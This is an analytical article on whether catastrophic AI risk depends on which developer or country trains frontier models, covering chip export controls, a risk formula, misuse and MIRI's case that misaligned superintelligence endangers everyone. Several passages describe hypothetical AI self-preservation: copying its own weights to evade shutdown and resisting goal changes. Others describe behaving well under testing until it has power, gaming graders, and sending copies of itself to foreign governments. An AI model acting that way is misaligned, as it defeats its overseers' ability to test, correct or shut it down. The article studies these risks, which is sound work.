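# Whether catastrophic AI risk depends on which actor trains a frontier model

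## Frontier models, the countries that build them and the chips they need

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. About a dozen organisations train such models or come close, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Many researchers and officials think these systems could one day cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether the risk depends on which organisation trains them. Some hold that a system nobody can control endangers everybody, whatever its country of origin. Others think the developer matters a good deal. Some of them argue that developers in rival states take less care, or that outsiders cannot check their claims to have taken care. Others argue that fewer developers would find it easier to agree on limits. The disagreement bears on existing US restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the advanced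 chips that frontier models depend on.

### Training, compute and chips

A frontier model is a very long calculation with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. At the start the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. The developer's software feeds in text, the model predicts the next token (a fragment of a word), and the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

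The next stage is post-training, in which the developer refines the model with worked examples, ratings of its answers and rewards for finishing tasks such as repairing a faulty program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition of an expert assessment, notes that developers have also made large gains by letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer.

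Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into all this, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions and multiplications). For the initial stage a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D the number of tokens. Each parameter costs about two operations when the model makes its guess and about four more when the software works out the correction. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 36 trillion tokens. The product is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need some 1,700 years to get through them. Ten thousand such chips working together would need about two months.

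Few organisations can compete because training a frontier model costs so much. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, reports that the compute behind the largest models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, while the cost of the most expensive training run rose from $600,000 to over $100 million. It projected that a run would cost $1 billion by 2027. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a guess of $25 billion to $75 billion for GPT-6, made before that model existed. Neither the projection nor the guess is an audited cost, but a university or a small firm could not afford either.

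Better methods can get more useful computing out of the same chips. Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup behind Kimi K3, claims to have raised its computing efficiency by 250 percent on constrained hardware. Astral Codex Ten doubts that such gains change the ranking for long, because rivals soon copy or steal them. It therefore treats the amount of compute as the main determinant of a model's quality, and estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years.

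Developers can buy compute only if someone will sell them the chips, and a handful of firms control several essential steps in the supply chain. The forum primer *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* lists the main steps they control. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. ASML of the Netherlands is by far the largest maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean and American firms lead in the memory that sits beside the processor, and two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, lead in chip design software.

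China has its own chip designer in Huawei, but its products are still well behind Nvidia's. According to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by the technology site Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion operations a second and Nvidia's Rubin R200 up to 50 quadrillion. The comparison is rough because makers' headline figures do not always refer to the same kind of work, but the Huawei chip also has half the memory and about a fifth of the memory bandwidth. Chinese developers do not need to own the chips they use, and have long rented computing time from data centres elsewhere in Asia.

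### The developers and their weights

Once a model is trained, anyone with the file containing its weights and enough hardware can run it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, so anyone may download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it to their needs with further training, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file, and customers send their requests to computers the developer controls.

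Closed models from American companies score highest. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index of general capability in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next. All three companies released new flagship models in November, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists these models along with a new closed model from Alibaba.

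| Country | Developer | Leading model, November 2026 | Weights | Source on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | TecAdmin |
| United States | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | TecAdmin |
| United States | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed; publishes a separate family, Gemma | TecAdmin, Tom's Hardware |
| United States | Meta | Muse Wonder | Closed | Tom's Hardware |
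| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published | People's Daily |
| China | Zhipu (also Z.ai) | GLM-5.3 | Published | Artificial Analysis |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Published | Artificial Analysis |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed; publishes other Qwen models | TecAdmin, Tom's Hardware |

Which companies belong on the list is partly a matter of judgment. xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs with the American group. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported a November ranking by users' votes in which models from Tencent and Xiaomi placed some way below the leaders. France has Mistral AI, a Paris company that has published the weights of many of its models but is not among the leaders in either ranking.

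Alibaba kept its newest large model closed, and some smaller American firms publish theirs, so "Chinese" and "open" are not synonyms, though people often use them that way. Still, three of the four Chinese developers in the table publish their best models, and none of the American ones do. The best Chinese models trail the American leaders by some months.

### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

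Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. It arises because training rewards whatever scores well, and the score only approximates what the developer wanted. The commentator thezvi describes a mild, current example in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra superb at hard problems but poor at working out what the user had asked for, and it tended to produce what an automated grader would rate highly. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it illustrates the problem.

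Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. This has not happened at a catastrophic scale. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2026 safety report treats it as a hypothesised risk in which at least one system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is difficult at best. In a hypothetical case, a model copies its own weights to machines its developer does not know about and keeps working there after the developer switches off the original. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but engineers may notice a misaligned model and turn it off before that happens.

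Misuse is the deliberate use of a working AI system to do harm, for instance to get help making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says several developers have released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices with weapons. The report lists misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions", according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The distinction matters because misuse depends on what a person or government intends, whereas even a well-meaning developer's system can malfunction.

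### Two origins of the dispute

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the leading AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Scientists in both China and the United States signed it, The Decoder reported in *Existential risk*.

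The sentence names no country or company, and it does not support the common reading that the danger is the same whoever builds the system. Someone could have signed it in good conscience whether they thought a Chinese model ten times as dangerous as an American one or the reverse.

Seven months earlier, the American government had acted on a concern about a specific country, China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, announced that exporters would need a licence to send listed advanced chips, or computers containing them, anywhere in China. It would refuse most applications by default.

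The bureau gave its reasons in the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China's military was using advanced computing to speed up planning and logistics, run autonomous weapons systems and improve calculations in the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also wrote that Chinese authorities were using AI tools to track and surveil citizens without regard for basic human rights. An accompanying press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), tied these uses to China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. At a public briefing, the bureau also linked the rules to a more general aim, repeating a phrase of Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government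 Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022).

Every harm on the bureau's list comes from a system that works as its owner wants. The stated purpose does not mention misaligned AI or developers losing control of their systems. So the extinction statement and the chip controls do not contradict each other, and plenty of people support both. The dispute begins when someone applies a conclusion about one to the other, as when an advocate of chip controls cites the risk of extinction as a reason to keep chips from Chinese companies, or a critic replies that a danger shared by everyone gives no reason to single out one country's developers.

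### Rules about actors and rules about activities

Governments can limit frontier AI by restricting particular parties or particular conduct. An actor-based control is a rule triggered by who the buyer or user is, and the American rule of November 2026 is a clear example. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies to chips for a data centre in Tokyo if the exporter knows that the centre will rent a great deal of computing power to a firm whose parent is in Beijing. A Korean tenant running the same software on the same chips would not trigger it. The 2022 rule depended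 mainly on where the chips went.

An activity-based control is a rule triggered by what somebody does, regardless of who they are. *Certified Safe* proposes one modelled on the American system for approving new aircraft. Any developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of compute would first need authorisation from a regulator, which would verify the developer's safety and security measures before granting it. The regulator would monitor the training, agree with the developer on a set of experiments, and allow release only if the results met its requirements. Anthropic and a Chinese company training in the United States would face the same procedure. However, *Certified Safe* concedes that compute may be a poor filter for separating dangerous models from safe ones, and an American regulator has no inspectors in China to check training there.

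### The view from Beijing

The dispute looks much the same from Beijing as from Washington, with the roles reversed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over the Chinese Communist Party allows. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes and questions that passage. An official in Beijing can reason the same way about American companies, and Astral Codex Ten notes that China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to America. Chinese state media also present foreign developers as the hazard. Xinhua describes Western companies' closed models as an arrangement in which "a few companies and nations monopolize AI's benefits and risks".

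The two sides can act on their worries in different ways. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips and can withhold them. China cannot do the same, and has instead restricted exports of raw materials that chipmakers need. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* quotes China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, calling the American controls "a bewildering level of unfathomable absurdity".

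## Which AI catastrophes depend on who trained the system

Actor-dependence is the difference in the risk of a catastrophe when one developer rather than another trains a system of the same capability. To work it out for a catastrophe C, fix what the system can do, leave the rest of the world as it stands when training begins, and swap the developer:

actor-dependence of C = P(C if A trains the system) − P(C if B trains the system),

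where P is a probability. Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, but the definition still rules out some comparisons that people often make.

Comparisons between actors have to hold capability fixed because a stronger system can do more damage, whoever owns it. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones, so a comparison of the two countries' current flagships is partly a comparison of capability. Actor-dependence also doesn't measure how large the risk is. If A and B would each have a 60 percent chance of losing control of a very advanced system, actor-dependence is zero even though the risk is very high. If the chances are 1 percent for A and 3 percent for B, B is three times as dangerous, but having A train the system instead would remove only two percentage points of risk.

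Hardly anyone gets to choose between an American system and a Chinese one. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is an online debate about the Chinese Communist Party, the US government and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. One participant suggests that a more realistic choice is whether a Chinese AGI follows an American one by six to twelve months or by three to six. Adding a developer can raise the risk even if the risk doesn't depend on who trains the system. If two developers each have a 10 percent chance of losing control, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 percent, whether the second developer is Chinese or American.

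### How a developer can matter

A developer can change the risk by building more or less safely. It, or its government, can put an obedient system to good or terrible use. Its presence can also change what other developers do, for instance by making them hurry. A rough formula combines these effects:

P(catastrophe) ≈ m × h + (1 − m) × u + r

Here m is the probability that the system ends up outside its developer's control, and h is the probability that an uncontrolled system then causes a catastrophe. The system obeys with probability 1 − m, and u is the probability that somebody then uses it to cause a catastrophe. The last term, r, is the extra risk from how other developers and governments react. Safety effort mainly lowers m, while the owner's character mainly affects u.

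The factor 1 − m explains much of the disagreement. Suppose one government has a 40 percent chance of misusing an obedient system and another has a 10 percent chance. If m is 10 percent for both, the choice of government changes the total risk by 27 percentage points. If m is 90 percent, it changes the total by only 3 points, because there will probably be no obedient system to misuse. Two people can therefore agree on how likely Xi Jinping and Donald Trump are to misuse an obedient system, but disagree about whether it matters which country builds one first, because their estimates of m differ.

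The formula also implies that helping a rival align its AI can increase the total risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that states have a reason to share what they learn about alignment, since none of them gains when a rival loses control. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But making a rival's system more obedient lowers m and raises 1 − m, which reduces the total risk only if h is greater than u, meaning that an uncontrolled system is more dangerous than an obedient one in that rival's hands. Rendall and colleagues think loss of control could be the worst outcome for a system far more intelligent than people, though someone who expects the rival to set up a permanent tyranny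 might disagree.

The reaction term can be large even if the developer behaves impeccably. Rendall and colleagues expect a race between the United States and China to cut the time available for alignment work, draw money away from it and encourage programmers to loosen restraints. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who fear that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Formal models of races address how strong this effect is and whether it grows with the number of developers. The effect does not require a real competitor. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Beijing is currently racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but think it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

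### What nationality stands in for

People who say that Chinese developers are more dangerous than American ones, or the reverse, usually have an attribute other than nationality in mind. They may mean that the more dangerous developers put little effort into safety, work in secret, are controlled by the state, or have leaders with bad aims. Nationality is evidence of these attributes, though sometimes weak evidence.

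Suppose three American developers would lose control of a given system with probabilities of 4, 8 and 21 percent, and three Chinese developers with probabilities of 8, 12 and 19 percent. The averages are 11 and 13 percent. Moving the work from an average Chinese developer to an average American one would reduce the risk by two percentage points, but moving it from the least safe American developer to the safest would reduce it by 17. These numbers are invented, but real developers in the same country do differ on at least one attribute, which is whether they publish their models' weights. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its best model, while Alibaba, also Chinese, keeps its newest large model closed, as Anthropic does. Someone worried about strangers removing a model's safeguards has more reason to group Alibaba with Anthropic than with Moonshot.

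Indifference to safety is also found among researchers of many nationalities, not just in two countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were far from the frontier, so the survey is weak evidence about today's leading developers.

The country where a developer is based can affect whether the public learns about its mistakes, even if the developer itself publishes little. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant argues that censorship in China would make the world less likely to hear about reckless decisions and near misses, and cites the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another replies that top developers are equally opaque because they publish little wherever they are. That reply addresses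 what companies publish, but not what their employees can reveal. A company in California can be as secretive as one in Hangzhou, but its employees can go to a newspaper or testify before a legislature with a much better chance that the public will hear them.

A country's attributes can also change quickly. Rendall and colleagues report that in early 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting department targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff. The AI companies were still American, but their government had put at risk much of its ability to check their work.

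The reaction term is an exception because it depends on nationality itself. A Chinese system that could find American submarines would alarm Washington in a way an identical British system would not, even if the developers had the same safety record and intentions. The alarm comes from the relationship between the American and Chinese governments, so an American system that could find Chinese submarines would likewise alarm Beijing.

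### Sorting the catastrophes

The table sorts six catastrophes by how much they depend on the developer. The ratings are judgments, and they compare developers with equally capable systems.

| Catastrophe | Actor-dependence | What matters about the developer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Moderate; close to zero if nobody can align such a system | Safety effort | Everyone suffers, but careful work may make the event less likely |
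| Accident in a critical system | Low to moderate | Testing, and candour about known faults | The operator decides where to install the system and whether a person can override it |
| Misuse by outsiders | Moderate to high | Security, safeguards and whether it publishes weights | Outsiders need access, which the developer can grant or refuse |
| Misuse by the owning state | High | The government's aims and the limits on its power | A working system does what the state wants |
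| Seizure of power by a small group | High | How many people can refuse, expose or block an order | The plotters need privileged access to an obedient system |
| War provoked by the race | High where a rival fears the developer, otherwise low | Which government it strengthens | States react to a shift in power, whether or not the system is safe |

A superintelligent system that escaped control could harm people everywhere, but this does not mean that every developer is equally likely to cause such a disaster. People often confuse the two claims. Rendall and colleagues describe how such a system could harm people without any hostility, for example by using up resources that they need. It could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running, and it would have no reason to spare the country that built it. To show that every developer is equally likely to cause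 the disaster, one would also have to argue that none of them knows how to align a superintelligence and that extra care would not help.

For accidents, who trained a model may matter less than who operates it. One example is a state delegating nuclear decisions to AI. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A model in that role could overlook something a human officer would grasp at once, or an adversary could manipulate it. Its developer may have trained it for office work without foreseeing this use. The danger then depends on how vulnerable the operating state feels, which is separate from how authoritarian it is or where it got the model.

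The risk of misuse by outsiders depends on the developer only while it controls access to the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own machines can refuse requests, watch for suspicious customers and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, a terrorist in any country can run the model on rented hardware. The decision to publish therefore matters a great deal, and the developer's nationality matters mainly because it helps predict that decision.

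War could break out before anyone has built a dangerous system. AI capability is harder to measure than missiles or aircraft, so each side may overestimate its own chances. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence impenetrable. A state that expected to lose its deterrent this way might attack while it still could. They note that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such plans, but even an unfounded fear could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

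They give several reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, already has a disputed status. This evidence is not enough to quantify the risk, but it does suggest that a scrupulous developer with a large lead could make war more likely, whether it is American or Chinese.

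### Stolen weights and other hard cases

The table assumes that the organisation that trains a system also owns and runs it. That assumption can fail in several ways.

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a carefully trained American model and give them to another government. The copy keeps the habits the model learned in training, although the new owner can alter them with further training and will probably remove the safeguards first. Responsibility for m is now split between the original developer and the thief, while u depends almost entirely on the thief. The original developer still matters because it chose how well to guard the weights. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, knowing who first developed a system does little to help us predict who will eventually use it. Rendall and colleagues also quote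 Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a misaligned AI could itself send copies of its source code to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world.

A similar problem can arise legally when a model is trained in one country and run in another. An American hospital can download Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained in China, and run it on its own computers. The Chinese government cannot switch that copy off or order it to do anything, but the copy would still contain any flaw left by training or harmful behaviour that somebody hid in it. By contrast, a foreign ministry that rents a closed model from an American company depends on the company every day, and the company can cut off its access. The trainer's influence over a finished model therefore depends heavily on who holds the weights.

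Japanese authorities could in principle shut down or inspect the chips in the Tokyo data centre that rents computing power to a Beijing company, but the company chooses the training methods and can move the finished weights to China. The location of the machines might matter a good deal for loss of control during training, because somebody has to be able to turn them off, but it hardly matters for anything the Chinese government might later do with the model.

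Governments can also take over companies. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If the United States did this by nationalising its leading developer, the engineers and the weights would stay the same, but the government would decide what the system was for. An estimate of u therefore has to average over the owners the system might have. For example, if the probability of misusing an obedient system is 2 percent for a company and 20 percent for its government, and the probability of a takeover is 50 percent, then u is 11 percent.

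The possibility of a government takeover weakens an argument that people sometimes make for American developers. A participant in the online debate about Chinese and American AGI praises the visions of the future that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have set out and sees nothing comparable from DeepSeek, but allows that the visions may be posturing. Even if they are sincere, they matter only while the two men remain in charge. The more likely a government takeover is, the more the comparison between American and Chinese companies becomes a comparison between the two governments.

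### Seizing power with an obedient system

The last hard case is an obedient system that belongs to a would-be autocrat, who could be of any nationality. Rulers and plotters have always needed other people. A coup requires officers who will move troops, and a police state requires clerks, informers and guards. Some of them may refuse, leak the plan or change sides. An obedient AI system could do much of their work, so the autocrat would need fewer people who might refuse. It could read everyone's messages, pick out likely opponents and write propaganda tailored to each citizen. If it also controlled enough drones or robots, it could use force.

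A head of government could use such a system to defy a court or cancel an election. A developer's executives could keep their best model for themselves and sell a weaker one. An engineer could secretly train a model to favour certain people, so that copies of it in the army or the civil service would later help those people. Power could also concentrate without any plot, if the owners of AI grew steadily richer and everyone else lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed at work.

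All these routes need a system that obeys someone, so progress on alignment makes them easier. They are also risky for the plotters, because using AI to bypass soldiers and officials leaves fewer people to check what the AI is doing. If the system turned out to have its own goals, the plotters would have removed the obstacles in its way.

The danger of an AI-enabled dictatorship depends on how many people must agree before the system carries out a serious order, and on whether anyone outside can see the order and stop it. Two companies in San Francisco could differ on both counts, so the danger is not purely foreign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to race ahead partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider the fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly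 could also empower dictators at home.

Some industry leaders who worry about China accept that being a democracy is not protection enough. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the essay's central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

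### Would Beijing or Washington use it worse?

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI assume that an obedient system would do more harm under the Chinese government's control than under the US government's. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* opens with a question from a citizen of neither country, who asks whether anyone has justified this assumption. The replies are opinions backed by little data, but they contain most of the main arguments.

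Participants who argue against Beijing cite the police state in Xinjiang, the crackdown in Hong Kong and the treatment of Tibet as evidence of what the Chinese government does to people who cannot resist it. A more general argument is that bad decisions are easier to reverse in the United States, whether or not Americans are kinder or wiser than Chinese people. American voters can replace their government every four years, and the courts, the press and independent organisations can obstruct it in the meantime. One participant thinks that American politics would shift rapidly if AI destroyed people's livelihoods, and that the country would have a couple of chances to change direction before anything became permanent, while China might have none.

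Participants disagree more about how the two countries would distribute the wealth from AI. One expects China to share it more equally, because American productivity has risen for decades while workers' wages have stagnated. Another answers that Xi has spoken against what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on strategic industry when the economy slows. Neither offers much evidence about what either government would do if AI made goods extremely cheap.

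One reply to the case against Beijing is that its aims are limited. In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) studied 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi and concluded that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the stability of its regime than with expansion. They used computer-assisted text analysis to track three phrases, "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States", and found little mention of global leadership as a goal. They argue that China's main concerns are almost all regional, go back at least to the nineteenth century, and did not grow as its economy expanded from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. A sympathetic post in the newsletter Pekingnology, also titled *What Does China Want?*, reproduces their abstract and part of their introduction.

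The article drew strong objections. A reader of Pekingnology pointed out that states rarely announce a plan to dominate others, so China's official language would look much the same whether or not it had one. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), a collection of scholars' letters responding to the article, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. Another argument in the letters is that, even if China's goals have stayed the same, its tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities, as its clashes with its neighbours show. Pekingnology's defence is that Beijing teaches the peaceful message to its own schoolchildren and Party members, which makes the message politically harder to contradict openly.

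China's national income grew fourteenfold without a matching increase in its territorial claims, which is decent evidence that ordinary economic growth does not make China want to conquer the world. It is much weaker evidence about a government with an overwhelming advantage from AI, because nobody could then punish it for seeking more. The objection about risk tolerance is more worrying here, since AI would add to capability. Limited aims would also not protect the people they cover. Beijing reserves the option of using force against Taiwan, and a government that never looked beyond its present borders could still use AI to control 1.4 billion people.

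The other main reply is that American institutions may fail too. Even participants in the online debate who favour the United States say that Trump is trying to degrade the checks on his power. Those checks also rely on people, such as the officials who carry out court orders, and an obedient AI system could replace them. If that happened before anyone changed the law to prevent it, the United States could lose its advantage in correcting mistakes when that advantage was most needed. People in Nairobi or Jakarta also have no vote in either country, so they would have to rely on American voters' concern for foreigners. One American participant thinks Americans have more of this concern than people in China, where those he spoke to were puzzled that a country might not put itself first, but he admits that he had only a limited number of such conversations.

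On balance, the case that Beijing would put the system to worse use is stronger on correction and domestic repression than on foreign conquest. But this comparison assumes that the United States can win without a war. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seemed to take for granted that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses. In the formula, trying to ensure that the better owner gets the system lowers u and may raise r. If the system might not obey anyone, lowering u matters less, but the added risk of war is just as large.

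Governments also change over time. China abandoned much of Mao's economic programme within a few years of his death, and the United States went from slavery to a Black president in less than a century and a half. The present character of either government is therefore a poor guide to what its successors would do with AI in the long run. That is a good reason to discount today's differences, but only if governments can still change. Mao's successors could reverse his policies because he had left no obedient AI system to enforce them. Such a system might let its first owner prevent change by detecting every rival early and enforcing the same instructions long after the owner was gone.

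## The argument that misaligned AI threatens everyone whoever builds it

Whether Beijing or Washington would put an obedient AI system to worse use matters only if somebody can build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody can, at least with anything like today's methods. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. They make their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter version, holds that a superintelligence would kill everyone "whether it’s built by a private company or by a military", in a democracy or a dictatorship.

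Yudkowsky and Soares in effect set m and h close to one for every developer in the formula P ≈ m × h + (1 − m) × u + r, so the owner's character hardly affects the total. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. If every developer had at least a 90 percent chance of causing the disaster, their chances could differ by at most ten percentage points, however different their safety work.

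The argument that misaligned AI threatens everyone, whoever builds it, depends on four claims: that developers cannot reliably set a superintelligence's goals, that people could not stop one with the wrong goals, that the damage would cross borders, and that a developer's extra care would not help.

### Goals that nobody chose

MIRI starts from the fact that training sets a model's parameters automatically, and nobody can read them the way they would read a program. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the national security site Lawfare, the book compares AI developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into behaviour.

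When MIRI says a system has a goal, it means only that the system keeps steering towards some outcome when obstacles appear. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it changes its plan after an unexpected move and keeps playing to win. A much more capable system of this kind would tend to resist being switched off or having its goal changed, even without any fear of death, because either would prevent it from achieving its current goal.

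MIRI divides the problem of giving a system the right goal into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue. Inner alignment means getting the system to pursue the chosen goal, which MIRI considers the more basic difficulty. Its main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until junk food appeared. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might come to pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training, and nobody would notice until circumstances changed.

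MIRI argues that ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake. A weak system has no real opportunity to seize power, and a clever one could behave well until it had one. MIRI compares these tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse high office. The first real test of an alignment method would therefore come when a failure could kill everyone.

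One objection is that a superintelligence might not need long-term goals. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a magazine review that agrees with about half of the book, complains that the book barely defends this assumption. Many people imagine a far better version of ChatGPT that answers questions brilliantly but has no goals of its own. MIRI replies that solving a long, difficult problem means pursuing an outcome through setbacks, so a system that could solve such problems would also pursue outcomes. That may not be true of every possible design. But as the reviewer concedes, companies are spending billions on agents that act independently, so a harmless question-answerer would help only if developers stopped there.

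The evolution analogy is easier to attack. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised natural selection, pausing it to check progress and add tests. Nor did evolution have to produce something that customers would buy and regulators would allow. In a review quoted by CPA (M-L), an Australian communist party, the philosopher Will MacAskill also calls the analogy weak and says the book conflates misalignment with catastrophic misalignment. A chatbot that flatters its users, for example, is misaligned, but not catastrophically.

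MIRI accepts that deep learning is less random than natural selection, but says that both find simple solutions that work and then build on them. It also argues that most goals, if a system pursued them without limit, would leave no room for people. These replies explain how training could go badly wrong, but don't establish that it would nine times out of ten. The Argument observes that a chatbot asked for two plus two will say four every time, so training can make some behaviour reliable. The reviewer was unsure, both before and after reading the book, whether developers could also make an AI's wants reliable.

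### Using AI to align AI

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that AI systems could help with alignment research. A system good enough to find useful methods might arrive before any system is good enough to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too clever to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls the second claim rather bold, and he finds it hard to rule out a system that produces useful ideas and can be trusted not to kill anyone.

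This disagreement is mainly about how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, engineers can use one generation to help test the next, and a method's success on the last five is decent evidence that it will work on the sixth. If capability jumps, engineers may go straight from systems that could not kill everyone to one that could. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier methods at that point to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

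Kraus thinks they don't make clear why they expect such a clean break. He suggests they may be thinking of how far human intelligence outran that of chimpanzees once our brains grew several times larger. MacAskill also complains that the book assumes a discontinuity without saying so. The Argument considers the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight the weakest part of the case. Gradual progress would give engineers more chances to notice that a method had stopped working, but it would not make alignment easy, since they could still miss the failure.

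### Whether people could stop it

As a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI admits that they could not run experiments ten thousand times faster, but they could simulate a great deal and test little, as the designers of space probes do. They might also prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which are quicker to build and test.

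Besides using up resources that people need, the system might try to stop them from building a second superintelligence with different goals. Even if it ignored people, waste heat from its factories could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Some economists answer such fears with Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which even a party that is better at everything gains from trade. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses after they invented the car.

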